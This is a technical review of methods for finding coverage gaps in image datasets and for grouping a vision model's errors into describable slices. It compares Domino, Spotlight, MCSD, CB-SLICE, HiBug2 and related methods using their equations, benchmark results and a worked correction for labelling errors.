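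A condition with no images has no embedding to flag. Simple counts by class have the same problem, since a class without images doesn't appear in the results. DataEval's *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset*, a tutorial for a newer version of the library, therefore compares the dataset with a list of classes that should exist. Its example is a collection of 2,130 small photographs from CIFAR-10 with planted faults. This comparison shows that frogs and horses are missing, while a plain count shows only that there are few birds.

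The tutorial also measures variety within each class, because a class can have 300 images that are nearly alike. The 300 ships are slightly altered copies of one picture, and their average distance from the centre of the class is about 0.16 of the typical value. The 300 cars are blends of two photographs, so they vary in only one direction. A third of the truck images are near-duplicates of others. No single measure detects all these faults. The ships score zero for near-duplicates even though they are all near-duplicates, presumably because the measure detects unusually close pairs and all the ships are equally close. Each fault was planted to suit one of the measures, so the tutorial illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Checking a dataset against a list of classes also won't reveal a missing condition such as snow, which would require a separate list of conditions.

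### How unevenly attributes cover classes

Some benchmarks do come with attribute labels. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026) used them in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* to measure coverage in the training sets. They calculated the share of each class's images that have each attribute. The table gives their results for celebrity portraits (CelebA), birds (CUB) and two sets of skin images (Derm7pt and MILK10k).

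| Training set | Images | Classes | Attributes | Pairs | Pairs with share below 5% | Pairs with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 | 2 | 39 | 78 | 26.9% | 0% |
| CUB | 5,394 | 200 | 312 | 62,400 | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| Derm7pt | 413 | 2 | 28 | 56 | 33.9% | 12.5% |
| MILK10k | 3,668 | 11 | 7 | 77 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are shares, so the same percentage can mean very different numbers of images. A share below 5% can still mean hundreds of images in CelebA, but in CUB, which has about 27 training images per species, it means one image or none. In three quarters of CUB's pairs, the share is at most 11.1%, or three images out of 27, so most pairs would count as uncovered under a threshold of 10 images.

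The zeros for MILK10k are not evidence of good coverage either, because its attributes are automatic scores between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no labels. Many small scores can give an attribute a non-negligible average even if no image clearly shows it.

Ahammed and colleagues caution that some of CUB's empty pairs may be impossible. Its attributes describe things like plumage, and collecting more photographs won't fill the pair for crows with yellow breasts, because there are none. The 53.9% is therefore an upper limit on the share of pairs that are empty but could be filled, and the true figure may be much lower. An expert would have to exclude the impossible pairs, as in the COMPAS example, which is a lot of work with 62,400 pairs.

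### Variety within ImageNet's classes

ImageNet has roughly the same number of images in every class, so a count by class shows no gap. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) compared ImageNet's variety with that of LAIONet, a dataset they built from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. They selected images by their captions alone. A caption had to contain a name for an ImageNet class and be close to the class's dictionary definition in CLIP's text embeddings. The second requirement removes, for example, Puma shoes from the cougar class. LAIONet has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

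For each class, the researchers measured how similar pairs of images were in CLIP's image embeddings. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less similar to one another than ImageNet's. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own validation images, and they did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet. The validation images came from the same selection process as the training images, so they could not reveal the problem.

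Wrong captions could produce the same result, since mislabelled images would make a class look more varied and lower the accuracy. Shirali and Hardt argue against this by using CLIP as the classifier. Its accuracy on the two sets differed by only 2%, so the LAIONet images do not seem harder or worse labelled overall. However, CLIP also helped select the LAIONet images, as the researchers acknowledge, which weakens this check.

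Their explanation is that workers chose ImageNet's images by looking at each candidate and deciding whether it belonged to the class, which favours typical examples. A caption contains much less information than a picture, so selecting by caption preserves more of the natural variety. ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set, supports this. It has three versions, in which an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of workers agreed that an image belonged to its class. The version with the lowest agreement was about as varied as LAIONet, and the versions with higher agreement were more like ImageNet. The comparison shows that ImageNet's classes are narrow, but it doesn't identify the conditions they lack.

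### Which gaps do harm

Counting images does not show whether a gap harms the model. In two experiments, Mousavi and colleagues left a group out of training entirely, so the count for that group was zero in both. A network trained to tell open eyes from closed ones without images of anyone in glasses was 91.5% accurate overall but 81% accurate on people with glasses. A network trained to tell men from women using only white faces was about one percentage point less accurate on Black faces than overall. In both cases the difference shrank as the researchers added images of the missing group, so the gap in the data was at least part of the cause.

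Asudeh and colleagues found a similar spread with the COMPAS records. They trained a model to predict whether someone had reoffended, leaving out one group at a time. Overall accuracy was 76%, but accuracy on the omitted group was 59% for men in the "other races" category and 39% for women in that category. The test groups were small, however. A related experiment tested only 20 Hispanic women, so each person accounted for five percentage points of accuracy.

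When a condition is present but uncommon, its rarity is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will fail on it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, used CLIP to assign each image in 12 datasets a value for 20 attributes, such as colour and material. Models generally classified images with common values well, but they did not consistently do badly on images with one rare value. The researchers then ranked each attribute's values from common to rare and added up each image's 20 ranks. Accuracy fell as this total rose, so an image that is unusual in many ways at once is more likely to be misclassified. This correlation doesn't show that rarity causes the errors, because a blurred or cluttered photograph may get odd labels from CLIP and also be hard to recognise, whatever the training set contains.

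Ahammed and colleagues found that networks represented attributes better in the classes where those attributes were common. To test the effect of coverage directly, they removed all the training evidence for 24 pairs of a species and an attribute in CUB, while keeping other examples of both the species and the attribute. They then measured how well a simple classifier could read the attribute from the network's embeddings, with 1 as a perfect score. With standard training on attribute labels, the score went from 0.675 to 0.665, a change well within the margin of error. The network may have combined what it learned about the species with what it learned about the attribute. It also started from DINOv3, a model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, which may well have included the missing birds.

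## Grouping a model's errors by visual similarity

Slice discovery methods start from a model's errors, rather than from counts of what a dataset contains. They take a trained model and a set of labelled held-out images, and look for groups of similar images on which the model does badly. Training images are of little use for this because a network often gets nearly all of them right, leaving few errors to group.

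The k-means grouping of chest X-rays relied on similarity alone, but later methods also use the errors to form the groups.

### How Domino works

Domino embeds the images, sorts them into slices and then names the slices. It uses CLIP embeddings for photographs. CLIP learned from captions, so Eyuboglu and colleagues expected it to place images close together when people would describe them similarly. CLIP probably represents X-rays badly, so for those they used networks trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

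To form the slices, Domino fits a mixture model. This assumes that each image belongs to one of 25 hidden slices, and that each slice has its own typical embeddings, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. The algorithm estimates how likely each image is to belong to each slice, updates its description of the slices to match, and repeats. This gradually raises the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

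Here zᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. P(j) is the share of images in slice *j*, and the other terms give the probability of the embedding, label and prediction within that slice. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, which appends each image's loss to its embedding and then clusters as usual. It often missed the failures, probably because the loss is only one number among hundreds and has little influence on the clusters.

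Suppose the model misclassifies an image that could belong to slice A or slice B. The image looks more like those in A, and its embedding is twice as likely there. But the model's wrong answer has a probability of only 0.1 in A, compared with 0.7 in B. If the slices are equally large and the true label is equally likely in both, the odds of A against B are

2 × (0.1 / 0.7)^γ = 2 / 7^γ

| γ | Odds of A against B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
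|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 2 to 7 | 22% | 78% |
| 10 | 1 to 141 million | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Domino groups images by appearance alone when the weight on the model's errors is 0. At a weight of 1, error counts for more than differences in appearance, and at 10 error determines the grouping.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. Appearance can still decide where an image goes at that setting, because real embeddings can also produce enormous ratios. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers and multiplies together a probability for each, so an image that fits A just 17% better on every number would still go to A. The researchers advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the model does well on them.

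The mixture model also includes groups that the classifier gets right, so Domino returns the slices whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of true labels. This rule would miss a slice with equal numbers of cats classified as dogs and dogs classified as cats, because the two mixes would be identical. Domino makes such slices less likely by starting each one from a single cell of the confusion matrix, such as cats classified as dogs.

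To name a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a slice of dogs in snow, the average mostly represents dogs, and subtracting the average dog should leave something closer to snow. Domino then chooses the phrase whose embedding *t* has the largest dot product with the difference:

t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. In tests on photographs with planted failures, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the cause of the failure. The correct name was among the top ten for 49% to 57%, so a user who reads ten suggestions will often find none that is right. Domino always returns a best match, even when no phrase in the list fits.

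### Regions, maps and directions

Domino divides up the whole collection, including the many images that the model gets right. d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search only for regions with many errors. Their method places a ball among the model's own embeddings, then moves and resizes it to make the average loss inside as high as possible. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

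kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the ball and a larger τ makes the ball smaller. Spotlight maximises the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σ kᵢ above a minimum S. Without this minimum, the ball could shrink onto the single worst image. To find another region, Spotlight lowers the losses of the images it has already found and searches again.

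For image models, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum region size, S, to 2% of the dataset. Regions of about 0.1% were hard to describe, and regions of about 10% included too many images with low losses. In a set of 10,000 images, a 2% minimum means each region has at least 200 images, so a region containing a failure that affects only 40 images must also include at least 160 others.

The team tried Spotlight on a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces. Spotlight found separate regions of faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black people in poor light, and Asian people, although it had no labels for age or race. The images with the highest losses showed no such pattern. On ImageNet, the regions often cut across classes, and one contained images of green plants, often with an animal hidden among them. Results on chest X-rays were less clear. Spotlight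 found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with high contrast, but both were also easy to spot among the images with the highest losses. The researchers were not radiologists and could not judge whether the other regions were meaningful.

PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, works on one class at a time. It reduces the model's own embeddings to two dimensions with scvis and adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate. A weight on this coordinate has much the same effect as γ. PlaneSpot then fits a mixture model, choosing the number of clusters with a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so a cluster with 20 errors among 50 images (0.4 × 20 = 8) ranks above one with 7 errors among 10 (0.7 × 7 = 4.9). Clustering is generally easier in two dimensions,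 but the reduction may discard the feature that separates the errors.

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear classifier for each class, without clustering, to predict from CLIP embeddings whether the original model will get an image right. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. If the classifier predicts errors well on images it was not trained on, the failure is probably systematic. Its accuracy on such images rose when the researchers planted stronger misleading correlations.

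The direction also provides a caption. The researchers start with a general caption *r*, such as "a photo of a cat", and a list of more specific ones, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". For each specific caption *c*, they compute

(c − r) / ‖c − r‖

and choose the caption for which this difference points furthest in the hard direction. Domino subtracts an average of images, whereas this method subtracts a sentence, and it doesn't have to decide first which images belong to the slice.

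| Method | Embedding | How it groups images | What it uses to detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP, up to 128 numbers after reduction | Mixture model over all classes | True labels and predictions |
| Spotlight | The model's own | One movable region at a time | Loss |
| PlaneSpot | The model's own, reduced to 2 numbers | Mixture model within a class | Confidence in the correct class |
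| Failure directions | CLIP | Flat boundary within a class | Whether each answer is right |

Jain and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the linear classifiers flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed many images of one subclass from each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes and used the names of each class's five subclasses as captions. The method ranked the depleted subclass first for 80% of the broad classes, compared with 20% by chance.

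A result on ChestX-ray14 is less impressive. Among X-rays without an effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% were taken from front to back, a position doctors use for patients who are too ill to stand. The share was 55% among the model's errors and 60% among the images the linear classifier flagged. The dataset records the position, so counting the errors by position would have revealed almost as much.

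A single direction can capture only one main failure per class. If a model fails on white cats and on cats in the dark, one flat boundary is a compromise between the two. Jain and colleagues leave separating several failures to future work.

### Measuring coherence directly

All these methods seek coherent slices, but none computes a coherence score for a finished slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI 2026, introduces such a score and a method built around it, MCSD.

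MCSD links each image to the ten images with the most similar CLIP embeddings. Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if image *j* is among the ten nearest neighbours of image *i*, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

MC(S) = (1 / |S|) Σ qᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of images in the slice. This is the average number of an image's ten neighbours that are also in the slice, so it lies between 0 and 10. A slice can score well even if it is long or curved, as long as each image has neighbours in it. Variance, which measures distance from the centre, would penalise such a shape.

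To find a slice, MCSD gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

while limiting the total weight to a chosen share of the dataset. The first term favours images with high losses, and the second favours images whose neighbours are also in the slice. An image that the model gets right can therefore be included if enough of its neighbours are. This makes it harder to create a false failure by picking out only the errors from a group on which the model usually succeeds.

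Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 planted failures from Domino's public benchmark. The table gives Precision@10, the percentage of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted failure.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare condition | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

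MCSD also had the highest compactness in every column, but that is weak evidence in its favour because it optimises compactness. Precision@10 is a fairer test, since it depends on labels that MCSD did not use. Yu and colleagues found that some models did better than average on slices that the benchmark listed as failures, so they kept only the worst slice in each case.

The researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits. It correctly identified 76.4% of the blond people overall, but only 33.8% of those in MCSD's slice, and the sampled faces from that slice were all men. Domino's slice had nearly the same accuracy, at 34.6%, but included many women. Spotlight found a less compact slice with 26.3% accuracy. MCSD is slower than Domino, taking 39 seconds instead of 1.3 on 3,056 images.

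The settings affect the result considerably. When the researchers raised the slice's maximum size from 5% to 20% of the blond images, its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 56.6%. For these portraits, they chose the λ that gave the most compact slice whose accuracy was still at least 15 percentage points below average, a rule that needs no labels for the failure.

MCSD needs only a loss for each image, so it also works for detectors. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and measured its average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct. Average precision was 71.4% for pedestrians overall and 53.8% in MCSD's slice. For traffic lights, it was 69.2% overall and 57.3% in the slice. The sampled images in both slices were night scenes. Spotlight found a traffic-light slice with lower average precision, 46.3%,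 but the slice was less compact. *VISLIX* (2025) makes slice discovery for detectors interactive, so a person can examine slices and test guesses about them.

### Adding reports and metadata

Hospitals usually have other data besides the image. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) also uses the radiologist's report and the scanner's metadata, such as the direction of the X-ray. It turns the metadata into short sentences and embeds all three inputs with BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model. It then concatenates the embeddings, shortens the resulting vectors and fits Domino's mixture model to them with γ = 10.

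The researchers planted three failures in classifiers trained on chest X-rays. In one, medical devices such as tubes were misleadingly common in patients without a collapsed lung. In another, only 2% of the training images of enlarged hearts were side views. In the last, 30% of the positive labels on frontal images were flipped. The table shows the average Precision@10, as a fraction, over 100 repetitions of each experiment.

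| Input to the mixture model | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| No grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

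The last row is the share of all errors that had the planted attribute. For devices, using all three sources was no better than using the image alone, and for wrong labels it was clearly worse. Metadata alone did best on side views, which is unsurprising because the metadata includes the view. The image and metadata together beat the image alone in every column, but by only 0.02 for wrong labels.

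Wrong labels were the hardest case, where half of the inputs did no better than no grouping. Each test set had 300 images, 60 of them from the weak group. When the researchers increased that to 90, every input improved. They also tried clustering only the misclassified images within each class, which more than doubled precision for most inputs, but they ran this just once. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because the method proposed up to five slices and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted failure, whereas a hospital would not know which slice that was.

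To explain a slice, the framework looks for words that are more common in the slice's reports and metadata than in those of correctly classified patients from the same class. It found "tube" and "line" for the devices, "lateral" for the side views, and "portable" for the wrong labels. "Portable" is a useful clue only if the user knows that portable machines take frontal images.

### Do similar images fail for the same reason?

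These methods assume that images with similar embeddings fail for the same reason. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that nobody fully understands how it depends on a network's design and training. In their example, a network identifies birds by their backgrounds, so its embeddings would mostly describe backgrounds, and a search through them could not easily separate the kinds of bird.

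Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping the rest of Domino the same. On trained classifiers for photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT, a network trained on images without captions, and both beat the classifier's own embeddings by nearly 15 percentage points in Precision@10. Their advantage therefore seems to come more from broad training than from captions, although CLIP beat BiT by 9 points when the researchers simulated a classifier's answers. The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own embeddings was much smaller for errors caused by misleading correlations. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as a chest drain, has to represent that cue in its embeddings.

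Plumb and colleagues found a different pattern on synthetic images of simple shapes, where methods that used the model's own embeddings were less affected by which features defined the failure than methods that used another network's. Every method had more trouble with failures that depended on an object's position. On ordinary photographs, Domino found more planted failures than Spotlight, partly because it used CLIP embeddings. No embedding is best for every kind of image, and users can't easily tell whether theirs groups the relevant failures together.

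A feature that the images in a slice clearly share may not be the cause of the model's errors. The X-rays that Jain and colleagues' method flagged were mostly taken from front to back, but the most extreme ones also looked blurrier and darker. The model could have relied on the position, the image quality or signs of how ill the patient was.

One way to check a description is to find other images that match it and measure the model's accuracy on them. Jain and colleagues did this by using CLIP to rank test images by their similarity to each caption. Accuracy was lower on images near the "hard" captions than near the "easy" ones, so the captions predicted errors. This test still relies on CLIP to decide which images match.

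Yu and colleagues instead added images that matched their slices to the training set. For the portraits, they added blond men and vintage-looking women without blond hair. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% after adding the same number of random images. On CheXpert, they added frontal views of ill patients and side views of healthy ones, and the worst group's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% for random images. However, the targeted CheXpert images may have helped simply by including more ill patients, rather than by changing the mix of views, because the reported accuracies imply that only about a tenth of the images were labelled as ill.

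### Tying slices to a model's own concepts

*CB-SLICE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, objects more broadly to using an outside model to describe failures. Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, but the classifier may have relied on different features from the ones CLIP describes. A description can then fit the images without explaining the errors, and it may also reflect CLIP's own biases. In one example, Domino gave a group of misclassified women the keyword "man", and another captioning method gave them "native".

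The proposed solution is a concept bottleneck model. One part predicts concepts from the image, such as "black bill" or "medium size", and the other predicts the class from those concepts alone. An error must therefore come from a wrongly predicted concept or from the step that predicts the class. Researchers can also change a concept by hand to see how the predicted class changes.

CB-SLICE first measures how much each concept affects the model's answer on misclassified held-out images. If ĉ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, its score is

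T = (1 − ĉ) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ is the model's original set of class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the sets it produces when the concept is forced to be absent or present. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class and fits a mixture model to the model's confidence in them. Extra loss terms favor slices whose images share both true and predicted concepts. To explain a slice, CB-SLICE changes each concept again and reports those that most affect whether an image belongs to the slice.

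The researchers tested this on four datasets with known failures. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most land birds on land and most water birds on water. In CelebA, the task is to tell men from women, and blond men are rare. MetaShift has mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and 90% of the pairs of ones are red. The table gives Precision@10 for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together.

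| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. First, it clusters only misclassified images, while Domino searches all the images. By the reported accuracies, the known weak groups make up about 5% of the held-out Waterbirds images but almost half of the misclassified ones, which makes them much easier for CB-SLICE to find. Second, CB-SLICE was given concept labels that included the conditions behind the failures: the backgrounds, the indoor and outdoor settings, and the colour red. HiBug2, a method based on named attributes, also received these labels, but Domino did not.

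Spotlight's low scores, at most 0.13 on these models, may also be misleading. The researchers ran the version of Spotlight released by Domino's team, and d'Eon and colleagues suspect that Domino's original comparison used learning rates too low for Spotlight to work properly.

CB-SLICE stands out more for its explanations than for its scores. On Waterbirds, Domino and the captioning method described a slice of misclassified land birds with words such as "beach" and "ocean". But the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone can't explain the errors. CB-SLICE found that the model had misclassified the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, so this mistake pushed the model towards predicting "water bird".

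In other slices, the model recognised every concept but still gave the wrong answer. For example, it correctly read two twos but gave their sum as 5, because that pair was rare in training. By contrast, in another slice it misread a right-hand 3 as a 2. The first failure calls for more pairs of twos in the training data, and the second for more varied handwriting. Describing what the pictures have in common would not distinguish these causes.

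To get this information, a developer has to build a special model and supply concept labels for its training images, which in Waterbirds meant 112 labels for the birds and four for the backgrounds. The special model can also be less accurate than an ordinary network on the weak groups, where accuracy matters most. The table compares the two models, trained on the same images, on some of these groups.

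| Group | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 75.0% | 63.6% |
| Outdoor cats | 68.0% | 38.0% |
| Indoor dogs | 76.0% | 42.0% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 69.8% |

The first three groups have only 44 to 50 images each, but the differences are all in the same direction. Some of the failures that CB-SLICE explains may therefore be failures of the concept bottleneck model and not of the network that a developer wants to use. The researchers note that a concept bottleneck can be added to an existing network, but they did not test CB-SLICE that way.

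CB-SLICE also sometimes relies on outside models. MetaShift has no suitable concept labels, so the researchers used CLIP to create them. The concept bottleneck model bases its answers on those concepts, but whether each concept matches its name depends on CLIP.

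## Grouping a model's errors by named conditions

Some methods label every held-out image with conditions that people can name, such as "night" or "partly hidden", and then search for combinations of labels on which the model does badly. Each slice therefore has a description from the start, whereas clustering methods group images first and describe the groups afterwards, often vaguely or wrongly. *CB-SLICE* also relies on named concepts, but it needs a specially built classifier, while image labels can be used to test any model.

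Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, grouped a model's errors by named conditions for tables, which already list the attributes of each item. For images, someone first has to choose the conditions and label every picture with the ones that apply.

### Conditions proposed by a language model

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had GPT write the vocabulary. Each attribute, such as "object pose", has tags for its possible values, such as "sitting". From interviews with engineers and a review of common errors, they concluded that models fail either because of the data (rare cases, misleading correlations) or because the task is hard (small or hidden objects). HiBug2 has prompts for both kinds of failure. To find problems in the data, it gives GPT pairs of images and prompts it for attributes that distinguish them. To find hard cases for a classifier,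 it prompts GPT for attributes that could make one class look like another. The attributes must cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole.

GPT next lists the possible tags for each attribute, adds any others needed to describe a sample of the images, and labels every image. Setting the list before labeling keeps the tags consistent. An earlier version, HiBug, took its tags directly from the data. Its tags for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so it could put similar images in different slices.

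Much like the coverage search by Asudeh and colleagues, HiBug2 avoids trying every combination of tags by using the fact that adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images. It starts with single tags and discards those with fewer than ten images. It then pairs the remaining tags, discards the small pairs, and joins pairs that share a tag. For example, (white, sitting) and (white, indoors) give (white, sitting, indoors). HiBug2 can't prune by accuracy in this way, because a model may do well on white bears and on sitting bears but badly on sitting white bears. Finally, it removes slices on which the model does better than on the more general slices they came from.

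This search was 115 times as fast as trying every combination of three attributes, and 510 times as fast for four. Labelling now takes over 95% of the running time, or about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 parallel requests. Developers can reuse the labels for every model they test on the same images.

Chen and colleagues count a combination as an error slice if the model's performance on it is 20 percentage points below its average. On 4,250 ImageNet pictures of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, HiBug2 found 1,086 three-attribute error slices for ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. ResNet-18 had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

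These slices overlap heavily, since 1,086 non-overlapping groups of at least ten images would need more than 10,000 images. Chen and colleagues tested whether the slices were separate faults by training ResNet-18 further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. On error slices that shared one of the two tags it rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, but on the other error slices it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. There are therefore far fewer faults than slices, and repairing one slice can make others worse.

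To test repair on a larger scale, the team added training images that matched the worst slices. The table compares this with adding the same number of images chosen by HiBug or at random. Scores are out of 100.

| Task and measure | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears, accuracy | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| Human poses, average precision | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
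| Cars and pedestrians, average precision | 65.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 |

The bear test set had only 250 images, so HiBug2 beat random selection by five or six images and HiBug by fewer than two. The detection result is more convincing because random images barely helped there.

### How labelling errors hide a rare condition

Chen and colleagues argue that GPT's occasional labelling errors hardly matter, because a few wrong images don't change a slice's average. That is reasonable for common conditions, but for a rare one, mislabelled images can outnumber the real examples, as they did with DeepFace's "woman" labels, and distort the slice's error rate.

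Suppose 500 of 10,000 images are night scenes, and a model gets 40% of the night scenes and 4% of the day scenes wrong. A labeller that is right 90% of the time, by night and by day, produces these groups:

| Label | Actually night | Actually day | Model errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 450 | 950 | 180 + 38 = 218 | 15.6% |
| Day | 50 | 8,550 | 20 + 342 = 362 | 4.2% |

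Only 32% of the images labelled "night" are night scenes, so the model's error rate at night appears to be 15.6% when it is actually 40%. The apparent rate is about ten points above the model's average of 5.8%, so it would fail HiBug2's 20-point test, although the true gap is 34 points.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, derive a correction. If e₁ and e₀ are the observed error rates on images labelled "night" and "day", and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of those labels that are right, the true error rate at night is

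(e₁ · p₀ − e₀ · (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.1557 × 0.994 − 0.0421 × 0.679) / 0.316 = 0.40, as it should. When the denominator is close to zero, the labels carry almost no information, so the method discards the slice.

To estimate p₁ and p₀, people check 60 images for each label. In the example, they would expect about 19 of the 60 "night" labels to be right. They could plausibly find 15 instead, which would give a corrected error rate of 50%, or 24, which would give 33%.

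The correction also assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which Gannamaneni and colleagues found is not always true. Their full equation has terms for this relationship, but they leave them out of the method because estimating them would take too much human checking.

### Conditions fixed by safety experts

Gannamaneni and colleagues take their vocabulary from safety engineers instead of a language model. The engineers describe the conditions in which a system, such as a self-driving car, is supposed to work. For pedestrians, these include age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and whether something hides part of the person. CLIP then labels each pedestrian by comparing the picture with a phrase for each possible value of a condition. This is called zero-shot labelling because CLIP is not trained on examples of these labels.

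An algorithm called SliceLine scores each label and each pair of labels by

α · (e_S − e_D) / e_D − (1 − α) · (|D| − |S|) / |S|

where e_S and e_D are the error rates on the slice and on the whole dataset, |S| and |D| are their sizes, and α is 0.95. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. A slice with 10% of the images gets a positive score if its error rate is about 1.5 times the average, but one with 1% of the images needs about 6.2 times the average. A rare condition therefore ranks high only if the model fails on it very often. The method runs the search once with observed error rates and once with corrected ones, then merges the two lists.

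Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on 202,599 portraits from CelebA, using the dataset's own labels as the reference. A ready-made classifier correctly recognised 94.4% of the pictures as showing a person. The method's top seven slices all involved hats and included the six worst slices according to the reference labels. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. In the other six slices, the corrected estimate was too high. For beardless people in hats, for example, it was 69% when the true rate was 51%. The team considers overestimates safer than underestimates.

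The hat failures are partly due to the classifier's categories. The classifier often labeled pictures of people in hats as "artifact", a class for man-made objects, and a hat is a man-made object.

The researchers also ran three clustering methods on the same portraits and examined the top slice from each. They calculated overlap with each of the five worst reference slices by dividing the number of images in both slices by the number in either.

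| Method | Images in slice | Error rate | Share of all missed people | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 61.8% | 64% | 0.13–0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 91.8% | 33% | 0.31–0.32 |
| Failure directions | 2,642 | 43.0% | 24% | 0.11–0.16 |

Domino put 64% of the missed people into one slice. A single condition is unlikely to explain so many errors, so the slice is probably too general to help a developer. Domino's suggested descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person". Jain and colleagues' failure-directions method produced a caption about hats but did not identify the combinations, such as women in hats.

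The comparison favours named conditions because the reference slices come from the same nine attributes that the new method uses. A clustering method that found a real failure outside those attributes would get a low overlap. The new method's advantage is that it names the right condition, even when many of the images in a slice don't match the name. For example, CLIP labelled 7,393 people as women in hats, while the reference labels give 2,947, so the overlap for that slice could not exceed 0.40.

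According to the method, a model missed 10.5% of adults with dark skin in Cityscapes street scenes, compared with 1.5% of pedestrians on average. But when people checked CLIP's "dark skin" labels, only about 55% were correct. If CLIP tends to apply that label in dim pictures, where the model may also miss more pedestrians, the correction's main assumption fails. The result is a good reason to check real labels, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap.

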